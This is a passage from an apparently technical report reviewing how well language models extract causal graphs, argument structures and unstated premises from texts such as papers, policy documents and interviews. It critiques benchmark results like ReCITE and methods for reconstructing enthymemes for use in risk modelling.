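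Arguments can contain links that no causal graph can represent. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) reproduces a short text whose writer concedes that sorting rubbish is annoying, objects that Germany still produces too much rubbish, and concludes that Berliners should become pioneers in waste separation. In the annotated version, an arrow marks the annoyance as a reason against the conclusion, and a second arrow runs from the point about too much rubbish to the first arrow. The second arrow ends there because the writer accepts that sorting is annoying but denies that this is a good reason not to do it.

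### What ReCITE measured

Saklad and colleagues built ReCITE, a benchmark that is the most direct test of these steps on long texts. They searched two open-access publishers for papers that mention a "causal loop diagram", a drawing of causes and effects that may contain feedback loops. From 646 candidates they kept 292 papers, each with one legible causal diagram by its authors. The diagrams average 25 nodes and 37 edges, and the largest has 140 nodes. The papers average about 40,000 characters.

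A language model removed direct references to the diagram from each paper. Saklad and colleagues then gave the text to ten models and asked each to build the causal graph, with exactly as many nodes as the authors had drawn. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, judged the results against the diagram and the text. Recall gave more weight to the nodes and edges that the judge considered central. Five of the ten models show the range:

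| Model | Node precision | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall | F1, nodes and edges | Edge F1, given node names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.535 | 0.551 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.460 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.295 | 0.266 |

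The models added little that the judge found unsupported, but even the best one recovered less than a third of the authors' links. Someone reviewing such a graph can therefore expect more missing links than invented ones.

The precision figures are high partly because links that only the text supports also count as correct. Only 33% of the links Claude Opus 4.5 extracted match the authors' diagram, but 88% have some support, including links the text only implies. So the judge found some support for more than half of the model's links that were not in the diagram, measured as a share of all its links. Someone who wants to know what a paper states would probably keep most of these. The recall figures do not show what share of a paper's stated links the models found, because nobody listed all the stated links.

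When Saklad and colleagues scored each edge in the same graphs as simply right or wrong, and only against the diagram, the best edge F1 was 0.297. Right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for partly correct links. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) illustrates this with a sentence about fishermen who saw large numbers of blue mussels on wind turbine structures. The reference link is that turbine structures increase blue mussels. One extractor might return "turbine structures decrease blue mussels", which has both nodes right but the effect wrong, and another might swap cause and effect. Both answers would score the same as a link between two unrelated things, and worse than no answer, because each counts as both a false edge and a missing one.

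The text never mentions about 12% of the reference nodes, which also lowers recall. If those nodes have as many links as the others, about 23% of the edges touch at least one of them (1 − 0.877²). A system that perfectly extracted what the text states, and added nothing, would then reach an edge recall of about 0.77. The best model reached 0.31, so the unmentioned nodes explain only some of the shortfall.

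Saklad and colleagues blame the rest mainly on causal reasoning, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.551 when given the correct node names, barely above its 0.535 without them. But the two scores measure different things. The 0.535 covers both nodes and edges and gives credit for links that the text supports but the diagram lacks, while the 0.551 covers only edges and counts only exact matches with the diagram. The closest score without the names is the strict edge score of 0.297, so supplying the names nearly doubled it. On the same comparison, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.111 to 0.266. The comparison is rough because a language model judged one set of scores and code computed the other, but choosing the diagram's nodes still seems to be a large part of the difficulty. This suggests having a person approve the list of nodes before the model draws any links.

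A paper about farming in China's Qinba Mountains shows how much the choice of nodes matters. In the paper's diagram, rainfall, sunshine and the amount of arable land each affect total grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left it out of its graph. It included arable land but linked it to cash crops, and it missed all three edges. An economist who read the same paper identified all three causes but linked them to total household income, a single node that stands in for two steps in the paper's chain, grain output and county GDP. Saklad and colleagues accept this as a valid summary, but under strict matching the economist would get no credit for any of the three edges. This is the only case in which they compare a person with the models, so there is no human score for the whole benchmark.

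They also measured explicitness, the share of a diagram's nodes that the text mentions directly or by implication. The models performed poorly even on the most explicit papers, and every model's F1 roughly halved from the most explicit third of the scale to the least explicit third. Paper length, diagram size and field made little difference.

Reversed links were rare. Saklad and colleagues report that about 1% or less of the edges that matched the diagram were reversed, but their breakdown adds up only if that is a share of all the edges the models drew. On that reading, the share among Claude Opus 4.5's matched edges would be closer to 3%. That is still low, and more encouraging than Meyer's first attempt with AMTAIR, in which several links pointed backward.

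Saklad and colleagues compared four language models as candidate judges. The judges' scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.91, so the ranking of the evaluated models is probably sound. The absolute scores are less certain, because DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by about 0.12 when scoring the same outputs, more than the gap between the first and eighth models in the ranking.

The models were told how many nodes to draw. In that way the task was easier than extracting a risk model in practice, where nobody knows the right number in advance. Saklad and colleagues suggest generating graphs of several sizes and choosing one. The models tested are about a year old, and there seem to be no published ReCITE scores for newer ones. Newer models would probably do better but would face the same missing nodes and arbitrary choices of detail, so their scores against these diagrams are unlikely to come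 close to 1.

### Claims and premises in arguments

Argument mining is an older field that deals with finding claims, premises and the links between them in text. Its test sets contain student essays, debates and web comments more often than risk reports, but they test the same steps one at a time.

Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, trained small language models to copy out a text while inserting tags around each claim and premise. Their best model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, reached an F1 of 0.89 on a collection of student essays. Human annotators of the same essays agreed with one another at 0.886. The same method scored 0.71 on transcripts of US presidential debates and 0.56 on web comments. The comments are loosely written and lack the clear structural signals of the essays. They also provided much less training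 data, with 195 claims compared with more than 2,000 in the essays.

The essay score is a little high because the scoring left out words that no longer lined up where the model had miscopied the text. When Elguendouze and colleagues realigned the texts and scored more of the words, the result fell to 0.85, below the human figure. Without training, the same model scored 0.11 on the essays, or 0.20 with one worked example in the prompt.

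Larger models need less help. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 33 existing data sets into a common format with 46 tasks, 16 of them in argument mining. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best at mining, with an average F1 of 0.54 from instructions alone and 0.60 with four examples in the prompt. Asking it to reason step by step added almost nothing. In ACE, by contrast, worked examples made small models worse, so a designer has to test examples on the model in use.

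One of the mining tasks is to mark where each argumentative passage in a web comment begins and ends. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.21 on this task. An answer counted only if it matched the reference span exactly, so an extractor that returned "may make ransomware attacks more likely" without "This practice" would score zero. Elguendouze and colleagues score word by word, which partly explains their higher figures. The exact boundary hardly matters for a risk model, as long as the extractor finds the claim and works out what "This practice" refers to.

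Results on the same task show that trained systems learn patterns specific to one data set. Ajjour and colleagues trained eight models on the web comments and, separately, on the other 45 tasks, which included three more data sets for marking passages. All eight models scored lower on the comments when trained on the other tasks. The best of them, Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model, fell from 0.27 to 0.17. According to Ajjour and colleagues, a 2025 study by Feger and colleagues also found that argument-mining systems transferred poorly between data sets, though it did not test large language models.

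Part of the reason is that the data sets define the task differently. One sorts passages into three types, including "claim", another into five, including "fact", and a third into six, including "anecdote". An annotator could label the sentence about supplier logins a fact under one scheme or a premise under another, or leave it out as background under a third. A system trained on any of these schemes would apply it to a risk report whether or not it fitted. A high score on essays is therefore weak evidence of how well an extractor will do on policy papers, and finding out how well it does on a set of reports requires labelling a sample of them by hand.

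Training does work when the test resembles the training data. Savingy and Yun converted 19 data sets into one format and trained another eight-billion-parameter Llama model on eight tasks. Training on each task separately improved the results on that task, and training on all eight together did not make the results worse.

Deciding whether a passage supports or opposes a claim is easier than finding the passage. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested GPT-5.2 on passages that people had already extracted. It was 91.9% accurate on arguments from debate websites and 78.0% accurate on sentences about eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and gun control. The second task is harder and closer to reading a report because the sentences could also contain no argument, while every debate argument was either for or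 against.

Pietroń and colleagues found that the models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt. They wrote four versions of each question and combined the answers by voting. This and similar techniques typically raised accuracy by 2% to 8%. The models still had trouble recognizing implicit criticism and matching an argument to the specific claim it addressed. In a risk report, a model that misses a criticism can record an objection as support, giving the link the wrong sign.

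### Policy documents and interviews

Vasileiou and Derendiaeva (2026), in *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation*, studied the texts closest to this report's subject. They took 100 extracts from disaster-planning documents, 25 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Two researchers marked 1,279 arguments and 7,215 links between those arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then identified the arguments with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.86, for an F1 of 0.91. The F1 was lowest for the British documents, at 0.82.

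These figures are much better than ReCITE's, probably mainly because the task was narrower. The prompt covered only explicit arguments, and each one had to have an identifiable subject, be relevant to policy, and either recommend something or describe a procedure. In the hospital passage, "Hospitals should therefore keep an offline copy" would qualify. "This practice may make ransomware attacks more likely" might not, since it neither recommends anything nor describes a procedure. Matches also only had to be close in meaning. So the result shows that a current model can find most of the explicit recommendations and rules in a policy document, but it is weaker evidence about causal claims.

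The results for links were worse. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva gave GPT-5.4 the marked arguments and asked which ones supported or attacked which others. It found about 35% of the pairs that the researchers had marked, and somewhat under half of the roughly 5,400 links it proposed were right. A set of fixed rules found 75% of the pairs, and 70% of the links they proposed were right.

That comparison favours the rules, because the links come from a theory of how governments write. In this theory, an argument that a state agency should educate the public attacks an argument that the public should share in decisions, even if the document never sets one against the other. The rules encode the theory, and the researchers who marked the links used a codebook based on it, while GPT-5.4 had only short definitions. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva had also refined the rules on American documents, where the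 rules scored best. The 35% therefore measures how well the model guesses an interpretation, and a test of links that documents state outright might give a very different result. Without a figure for agreement between the two researchers, it is also unclear how often a second reader would have drawn the same links.

Interviews are a more direct test of causal claims. Causal Map (2025), whose software helps researchers collect such claims, had GPT-4 read part of an evaluation of a farming and nutrition programme that expert analysts had already coded by hand. The test used three sources with 163 statements, about 15 pages in all. For each claim, the model had to return the statement number, a word-for-word quotation, the cause and the effect. It was also told to ignore hypothetical cases and wishes, which should exclude the recommendation in the hospital passage.

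People then rated each link on whether it named the right cause and effect, whether the passage made a causal claim, whether the claim was more than hypothetical, and whether the direction was right.

| Version | Links found | Links with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| No list of labels | 180 | 84% |
| Partial list of labels from the human coding | 172 | 87% |

Either way, the model produced about 150 links with no fault that the raters could see. Causal Map checked recall only by comparing the number of links with the number in the human coding, which is a weak check because two lists of the same length can contain different links. The detailed maps did differ, but they were broadly similar once the team kept only the most frequent links and grouped the labels under general headings. The sample was small and fairly easy, the rating was informal, and the people who ran the test also make the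 software.

An arrow in these maps means that somebody claims one thing influences another. When Causal Map announced the study, it said the aim is to assess the strength of the evidence for a link, not the strength of the link itself. This suits the first stage of a risk model, because the extractor need not decide whether the speaker is right. But the format has no field for whether a cause raises or lowers its effect. Only labels such as "employment" and "unemployment" record that information, and it could easily be lost when someone groups them.

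### Preset links and invented quotations

An extractor can also work from a fixed list of links and look for passages that support them. *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors* (Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh, 2026) did this for research on human error in nuclear plants, aviation and other dangerous work. Experts first defined 19 factors, such as leadership and training, and 38 links between them. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then read 266 publications. For each piece of evidence, it had to return the name of the link, an excerpt from the source and a sentence explaining why the excerpt supported the link.

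Cheng and colleagues chose the model after a trial on a single document, in which GPT-5-mini found eight links, GPT-5 seven and Grok-4 three. They had no reference answers, so they could not tell which model was right more often.

The pipeline returned 1,538 records, of which 1,482 (96.4%) used a link from the list. The other 56 combined two real factors into a link that the experts had not included. Cheng and colleagues warn that the 96.4% does not measure accuracy, because a record can have a valid label and an excerpt that does not support it. One record was labeled as the design of policies affecting decisions. Its excerpt was a remark that a faster process might help research keep up with new technology, and the reviewer rejected the record because the remark was about the importance of the research.

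Even an accepted record can leave out a source's hedging. According to one excerpt, better communication and inclusive training "could help increase mutual understanding" between two groups and "might improve transparency". In the model's explanation, the sentence "explicitly claims" that training improves both. The reviewer accepted the record, which was reasonable because the passage supports the link, but someone who read only the explanation would think the source's claim was stronger than it was.

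The pipeline found at least one supporting excerpt for each of the 38 links, ranging from 116 for the most common link to one for the rarest. This result is less reassuring than it seems because the prompt asked only for passages that support a listed link, so the model had no way to record a passage that denies one. If the list had included "paying a ransom reduces the risk of a second attack", the model would have had to ignore the evidence against that link in the hospital passage or wrongly cite it as support.

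Cheng and colleagues also list fabrication among the pipeline's faults, along with weak or incoherent excerpts. They do not report how often fabrication occurred, and people did not independently check every record. The prompt had asked for direct excerpts, so asking for quotations does not by itself prevent a language model from making some up.

Searching the source for a quotation's exact words will catch invented quotations, but it will also flag some genuine ones. Converting a PDF to text can break sentences and garble characters, so a correct quotation may fail to match. Language models also miscopy. Elguendouze and colleagues told their models to reproduce the text unchanged, but the trained Llama model preserved only 92% of it. Most of the differences were formatting failures, but some were substituted words, and changing a single word such as "may" or "not" can matter a great deal.

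A program can sort quotations into exact matches, near matches and those with no close match in the source. It can replace a near match with the source's exact wording, which restores any hedge the model dropped. It can discard quotations with no close match or send them to a person to check.

Better still, the program can number the sentences of the source, have the language model return only the numbers of the sentences it cites, and copy the words itself. Elguendouze and colleagues suggest a stricter method for their own task, in which the model can produce only the next word of the source or a tag. Both methods make invented quotations impossible, but the model can still choose the wrong sentence. For example, it could cite the third sentence of the hospital passage as evidence that paying a ransom prevents a second attack.

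## Recovering premises and mechanisms a text leaves unstated

Language models recover less when an author leaves more unstated, as the ReCITE scores showed. The omission may be a premise, which belongs in a causal graph as another parent of the effect, or a mechanism, which belongs between the cause and the effect.

In the novice-attacker example, the implicit premise was that some people want to attack but have lacked the skill. If that is false, the argument fails. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026) gives an example of an implicit mechanism. People who say that climate change causes drought usually leave out the steps in between, such as shifts in rainfall and longer dry periods. If those steps were wrong, climate change could still cause drought in another way, perhaps because hotter air dries out the soil.

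An argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated is called an enthymeme. Writers often leave out what every reader already accepts because spelling it out would be tedious. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, note that speakers also prefer not to state reasons that may be weak. They cite a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly let it pass when a slogan hinted that the Left would bring in property taxes, but objected at once to pilot versions that stated such claims outright. The premises missing from a risk report may therefore be the ones that most need checking.

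### When a premise is missing

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are. A premise is missing when the stated premises do not entail the conclusion but would if another premise were added. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of the premise "the weather report predicts rain" (r) and the claim "you should take an umbrella" (u). The premise alone does not entail the claim ({r} ⊬ u), but it does when combined with the rule "if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella" ({r, r → u} ⊢ u).

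This condition shows that something is missing, but not what. The hospital passage recommends an offline copy of the records because it "limits the damage when an attack succeeds". Any of these premises would complete the argument:

| Added premise | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| If an offline copy limits the damage, hospitals should keep one | A good reason not to keep one in spite of the benefit |
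| Hospitals should do everything that limits the damage from an attack | A measure that limits the damage but is not worth having, such as going back to paper |
| An offline copy costs less than the damage it prevents, and hospitals should take every measure of which that is true | Figures for the cost and the damage |

Each of these premises makes the argument valid, but the one in the top row would do so for any argument. Pastor and Oostdijk mention the well-known objection that anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion", so validity cannot distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one. The middle premise commits the author to a rule that few people would accept. The premise about cost is the most useful for a risk model because the hospital could measure it, but the passage does not mention cost.

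### Asking the language model directly

The simplest method is to give a language model the text and ask it for the unstated premises. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on peer reviews from an AI conference, to find criticisms that rest on a false, possibly unstated, premise. The model received detailed instructions and the whole paper under review, but mostly failed to produce reconstructions that were both valid and faithful to the reviewer's argument.

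They then built an engine that checks each reconstruction. A language model translates the premises and conclusion into logical formulas. A SAT solver, which determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they do, the language model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is faithful. When a reconstruction fails either test, the engine returns it to the model with an explanation, for up to ten rounds. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every reconstruction was valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average.

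Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, extended the engine from peer reviews to arguments in general, naming the new version GAAR. They compared it with direct prompting. To measure faithfulness, they had a language model choose the better of two reconstructions of the same argument, so a method as good as GAAR would win 50% of the time.

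| Method | Valid reconstructions | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly, no extra reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly, highest reasoning effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| The 2025 engine | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR | 100% | – |

The 2025 engine always produced a valid argument but still lost almost four comparisons in five, partly because it tended to turn inductive arguments, which generalise from cases, into deductive ones that their authors never made. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort almost matched GAAR on faithfulness without any logical check. So the solver guarantees validity but adds little faithfulness beyond what a good direct prompt achieves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran GAAR and judged the comparisons, though a human check found 89.5% of its judgments correct.

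The 2025 engine was designed on the assumption that every argument could be made valid, whereas GAAR first checks for fallacies and leaves an argument invalid if it finds a formal one. For arguments that are reasonable but not deductive, GAAR can add the all-purpose premise from the top row of the hospital table, so some of its perfect validity score comes from a premise that would make any argument valid. In *ReviewScore*, annotators rated how trivial each premise was, and one way of scoring the argument ignored the trivial ones.

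Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments, more than half of them written by language models. It found about eight premises per argument and classed 41% of the premises as implicit. A human reader would probably report fewer, because GAAR's validity requirement leads it to add premises that most people would not notice were missing.

### Testing proposed premises with logic

Feng and Hunter use a language model only to propose premises, and leave the rest of the work to other programs. Their pipeline has four steps:

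1. DeepSeek v3.2 reads a premise and a claim and writes a chain of one, two or three short statements leading from one to the other. For comparison, it also writes a chain that leads away from the claim.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and code turns the graph into a logical formula.
3. Because two sentences rarely use the same words, the pipeline treats parts of the formulas as identical if their meanings are similar enough. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" score 0.85, which is above the threshold in that example.
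4. A SAT solver tests whether the premise and the chain together entail the claim.

The parser drops verb tenses, so it would represent "attacks have increased" and "attacks will increase" identically, which is a serious loss in a text about risk.

Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on debate arguments and on short stories with a missing middle. One story begins with Jane, who teaches piano, and ends with her spending the morning over coffee and a book. The missing explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table gives the share of 250 items from each data set in which the pipeline found that the claim, or the end of the story, followed.

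| Added between premise and claim | Stories | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The data set's own correct premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated statement | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated statements | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated statements | 0.716 | 0.560 |

Longer chains did better, but the top two rows make that hard to interpret. With nothing added, the pipeline still found an entailment in about half of the stories, even though, for example, teaching piano does not entail a morning of coffee. The loose matching of meanings evidently finds entailments that do not exist. If the test measured recovery of the right premise, the correct premise from the data set should have scored near the top, but it barely improved on adding nothing. The generated statements did much better, probably because their wording was closer to the claim's. Feng and Hunter also point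 out that they tested classifying fixed candidates, not generating premises freely, which is what an extractor would have to do.

In a later paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the language model whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim and asked it to write the steps in between. The solver then had to recover the relation from the formulas. On 420 pairs from a collection of short argumentative texts, a third of them unrelated, accuracy rose from 0.426 with no added steps to 0.512 with one and 0.555 with four, then dropped slightly with five. Random guessing would score 0.333. Since the model was given the relation before it wrote the steps, most of the remaining errors probably come from the translation into logic.

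### Filling in the chain between a cause and an effect

Allein and Moens study mechanisms rather than premises. They took 276 cause-effect pairs that experts had extracted from Reddit and X posts about climate change and had language models fill in the unstated chain of events between each cause and its effect. They compared three methods: the model writes the whole graph at once, lists as many chains as it can for code to merge into a graph, or builds the chains one event at a time.

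The step-by-step method is a tree search. Starting from the cause, the model proposes three possible next events after the words "this leads to", and the program prevents it from reusing words so that the proposals differ. The model then continues each branch until it reaches the effect or has taken eight steps. A branch that reaches the effect scores 1 and any other scores 0, and the search returns more often to branches that scored well or that it has rarely tried. A chain of false steps that reaches the effect therefore scores the same as a chain of true ones. Allein and Moens considered rewarding correct steps but saw no reliable way to judge them.

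To check the finished graphs, two annotators extracted 653 pairs of causes and effects from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Allein and Moens then added indirect pairs, so that if A causes B and B causes C, the database also lists A as a cause of C. This raised the total to 1,560, so more than half of the "scientifically validated" pairs are deductions from the reports. Such deductions usually hold but can fail. An earlier study, *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025), gives a chain from cold to narrowed blood vessels, raised blood pressure, stroke and death. Each link can hold, but most people who get cold do not have a stroke.

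These are some of the results for the pairs from X. GPT-4o generated the links in every row except the last, which merges chains from nine models.

| Method | Links generated | Links that could be checked | Share of those correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph at once | 1,744 | 20 | 100% |
| All chains at once | 5,606 | 23 | 100% |
| Step by step, 20 rounds | 7,459 | 88 | 83% |
| All chains at once, nine models | 76,812 | 545 | 95% |

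About 99% of the links were not checked, and the percentages in the last column mean less than they appear to. A link counts as checkable only if the database has a path between its two events, and as wrong only if that path runs the other way. An invented link between two unrelated events is therefore uncheckable and cannot lower the score. In effect, the test measures whether the models get the direction right between events that the database connects, where guessing would be right about half the time.

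The code matches events by comparing the letters in two phrases and accepts a similarity of 0.75 or more. "Increase in rainfall" and "decrease in rainfall" score 0.90, so the code could accept a link because it resembles one with the opposite meaning. Allein and Moens acknowledge that matching letters does not guarantee the same meaning.

Allein and Moens also could not use the database to check whether the models had found the correct intermediate events. Only four of the 276 original pairs had a confirmed path with an intermediate event in the database, which they considered too few to analyse.

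The models were given only the cause and the effect, not the post they came from, so a climate scientist and a sceptic who named the same cause and effect would get the same chain. Allein and Moens describe the graphs as explanations that people might have in mind, which may be incomplete or false. That is a reasonable aim, but the method cannot recover what a particular author thinks.

The 2025 study shows that one pair can have many explanatory chains. On the pairs from X, Mistral Nemo averaged about four chains per pair and Llama 3.1 Nemotron about 20, with 173 for one pair. For the claim that climate change puts species at risk of extinction, OpenAI's o1 produced one chain through earlier seasons and mistimed breeding, and another through acidic oceans and collapsing fish populations. Both are plausible, but an author writing about songbirds would have meant only the first.

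Ten master's and PhD students judged 36 of o1's causal chains, with four students per chain. The majority accepted every link in 27 of them, but the students' agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.084, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models' judgments were also unreliable. When Allein and colleagues reversed the links and asked whether the effect caused the cause, the models still answered yes about half the time. Some of those answers may be right, because climate processes do feed back into one another.

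### High ratings on short arguments

Of the methods covered here, the system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) produced the implicit premises with the best human ratings. It identifies the parts of an argument and the links between them, then prompts a language model for plausible implicit premises for each link. Two annotators rated the premises from 1 to 3, based on whether they were adequate, missing or redundant. The mean score was 2.86, and the annotators gave the same score 95% of the time.

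The test used 42 arguments from a textbook on argument analysis, averaging 332 characters (roughly 55 words). The papers in ReCITE are about 120 times as long. Textbook arguments are also chosen to be complete enough to analyse in a few lines, while a policy paper may state a claim on page 3 and give its reasons on page 30.

The ratings probably would not hold for such papers, because each added premise depends on a link that the system has already drawn. If that link is wrong, the premise will justify a step the author never took. Pirozelli and colleagues tested how accurately links were drawn in longer texts, with the correct claims and premises supplied. The F1 was 0.52 on biomedical abstracts but 0.23 on student essays, which are much longer. They left out the implicit-premise step there, so there are no ratings for implicit premises in longer texts.

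The added premises can also repeat one another. One example argues that thieves must have escaped by the short corridor because the guard in the long one saw nothing. The system added five premises, four of them variations on the idea that a serious, well-trained guard stays awake and notices people. Another diagram has the same implicit premise twice, word for word. This repetition only makes an argument map untidy, but it can distort the probabilities in a risk model. If the four variations were treated as separate conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, their combined probability would be about 0.66, even though they are really one assumption with a probability of 0.9.

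### A sentence about incentives

Meyer gives a hypothetical example of the kind of sentence on which AMTAIR might fail. In the example, current methods might achieve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), but "economic incentives pushing toward capability development at the expense of safety" create a situation in which "technical solutions alone appear insufficient". Meyer thinks AMTAIR might extract a claim about alignment and a claim about incentives without connecting them, but does not report a run in which this happened.

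Meyer attributes such failures to missing linguistic markers, but "create a dynamic where" in this sentence marks causation as clearly as "leads to". A careful extractor should at least draw a causal arrow from the incentives to the insufficiency. The sentence leaves out why methods that work would not be enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that current methods would align a system with probability 0.6 if the incentives did not exist, and that the incentives halve this chance. If the extractor leaves the two claims unconnected, the graph gives a 0.4 risk of a misaligned system, and the incentives have no effect on it. With the connection, the risk is 0.7. But there are several ways to make the connection:

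| What the incentives do | Risk now | Risk if a law makes every developer use the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Half of developers skip methods that work, because using them takes time | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Research on the methods loses funding, so they are half as likely to work | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Half the time, systems become too capable for methods that would otherwise have worked | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The choice of row does not affect the current risk, but it greatly affects what the model implies about policy. The law helps only if developers are skipping methods that work. More research funding would help if the methods are unfinished, and slower development would help if the systems are outgrowing them. The sentence fits every row, so an extractor that silently picks one may attribute a policy view to an author who does not hold it.

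### The author's assumption or the language model's

There is still a respectable case for adding such steps. *DeepA2* (2021), a framework for analysing arguments with language models, treats a reconstruction as an "interpretative hypothesis", the best available explanation of the text, and lets the analyst rebuild or even repair the argument. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a stricter version that assumes from the start that the conclusion follows from the premises and discards any formal reading in which it does not. This assumption applies the principle of charity. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can interpret other people without assuming a good deal of agreement with them.

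Writing out unstated steps also lets people check them. In *ReviewScore*, language models agreed with human experts significantly more often when judging a reviewer's criticism premise by premise than when judging it as a whole.

Pastor and Oostdijk warn that anyone who attributes unstated assumptions to an arguer risks creating a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to refute. Reading an argument charitably carries the opposite risk. If the extractor supplies a good premise for a bad argument, the reader never learns that the argument had a gap, which may be the most important finding in a risk report.

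The steps a language model adds to an argument can drift far from what the writer meant. In one example from Feng and Hunter's later paper, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. When asked for a single connecting step, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is close to what the writer must have meant. When asked for six steps, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and harm human health. It then wrote that this shows inadequate waste management, which makes landfills a bad solution. Each step is plausible, but the writer, who complained about a smell, now appears to be making a claim about public health. A critic could refute that claim without answering the original complaint.

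Pietroń and colleagues found similar errors when models only had to label arguments. In 1,146 cases, the models brought in context that was absent from the passage but common in public debate. In another 685, they attributed an intention that the passage did not support, which turned support into opposition or the reverse. They also treated 2,030 factual or statistical statements as neutral when the writer was using them to argue. Telling models not to infer anything unstated would therefore cause other errors. Vasileiou and Derendiaeva accept this trade-off, since their prompt admits only arguments that the document states explicitly. In a risk model, the same rule would leave out premises that many conclusions need.

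The best evidence that an added step was part of the author's reasoning would be the author's confirmation. The ratings and tests above do not provide this, because they measure whether a step is adequate, valid or plausible to somebody else. But an author who is shown a single sensible premise may agree to it out of politeness, or because it improves the argument. It would be better to ask for the missing link before showing any candidates, or to show several and ask which one the author had in mind. If the author is unavailable, their other writings can help. For example, an author who has argued elsewhere that developers already use every available safety method is unlikely to have meant that they skip them.

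Repeated runs take less effort but give weaker evidence. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that the structure of the arguments they generated varied considerably between runs, and they suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. Choosing one discards useful information about what the author meant, because the variation may show that the text allows several readings. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the author intended a step, because a language model may add the same step every time from its training data.

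A control run can help show whether an added step came from the document. The language model fills the gap twice, first given the whole document and then given only the cause and effect, as in Allein and Moens's method. If the same step appears both times, the model did not need the document to find it. The author may still believe it, since authors share many common beliefs, but the document has provided no evidence for it. If the step appears only when the model has the document, some passage probably prompted it, and the extractor should be able to cite that passage. Another test is to edit the document to favour a different explanation and see whether the added step changes.

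Rival completions are the most practical check for a long report. The extractor asks for several steps that would each close the gap, then searches the document for passages that favour one of them. In the incentives example, if the author later calls for mandatory safety standards, the author probably thinks that developers skip methods that work. If the author calls for public research funding instead, a shortage of research is the more likely explanation. When nothing in the document favours any of the steps, the extractor can still record their shared claim that the incentives make alignment less likely, and keep the specific explanations in the file as labelled alternatives. This also prevents the language model from assigning a probability to a step it chose.

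Even with all of this, some cases will stay open, because careful people disagree about them too. Pastor and Oostdijk asked trained annotators to decide whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, and their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516, where 1 is perfect). In an older study they cite, people wrote out the missing premises for the same arguments, and their wording overlapped by only 32%, although different words can express the same premise.

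Sometimes the author had no specific mechanism in mind. Someone may write that climate change causes drought, citing scientists, without any idea of how it happens. The author's mechanism should then be recorded as "none stated", even if the language model can supply a true one.

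## Merging extracted claims into one model

Extraction usually produces many small graphs because pipelines split long reports into chunks, a literature review covers hundreds of papers, and a language model can produce a different graph from the same document on each run. Estimating a risk requires merging these graphs first, because the same event often appears in several of them under different names.

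Suppose two passages about the hospital each yield a chain that ends in lost records. One chain starts with "ransomware gets in" and the other with "criminals encrypt the files", and each gives a 3.2% risk. If nobody notices that they describe the same event, the model will contain two separate dangers and give a risk of about 6.3%. Merging different events is also a mistake, as it would be with "an attack" and "a second attack" in the hospital passage.

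Merging can also create claims that no author made. One text might say that ransomware takes the hospital's systems offline, which destroys records, and another that a power cut takes the systems offline, which delays operations. Once the two "systems offline" nodes become one, the model has a path from a power cut to destroyed records, and that causal link may well be false.

### When two labels name the same event

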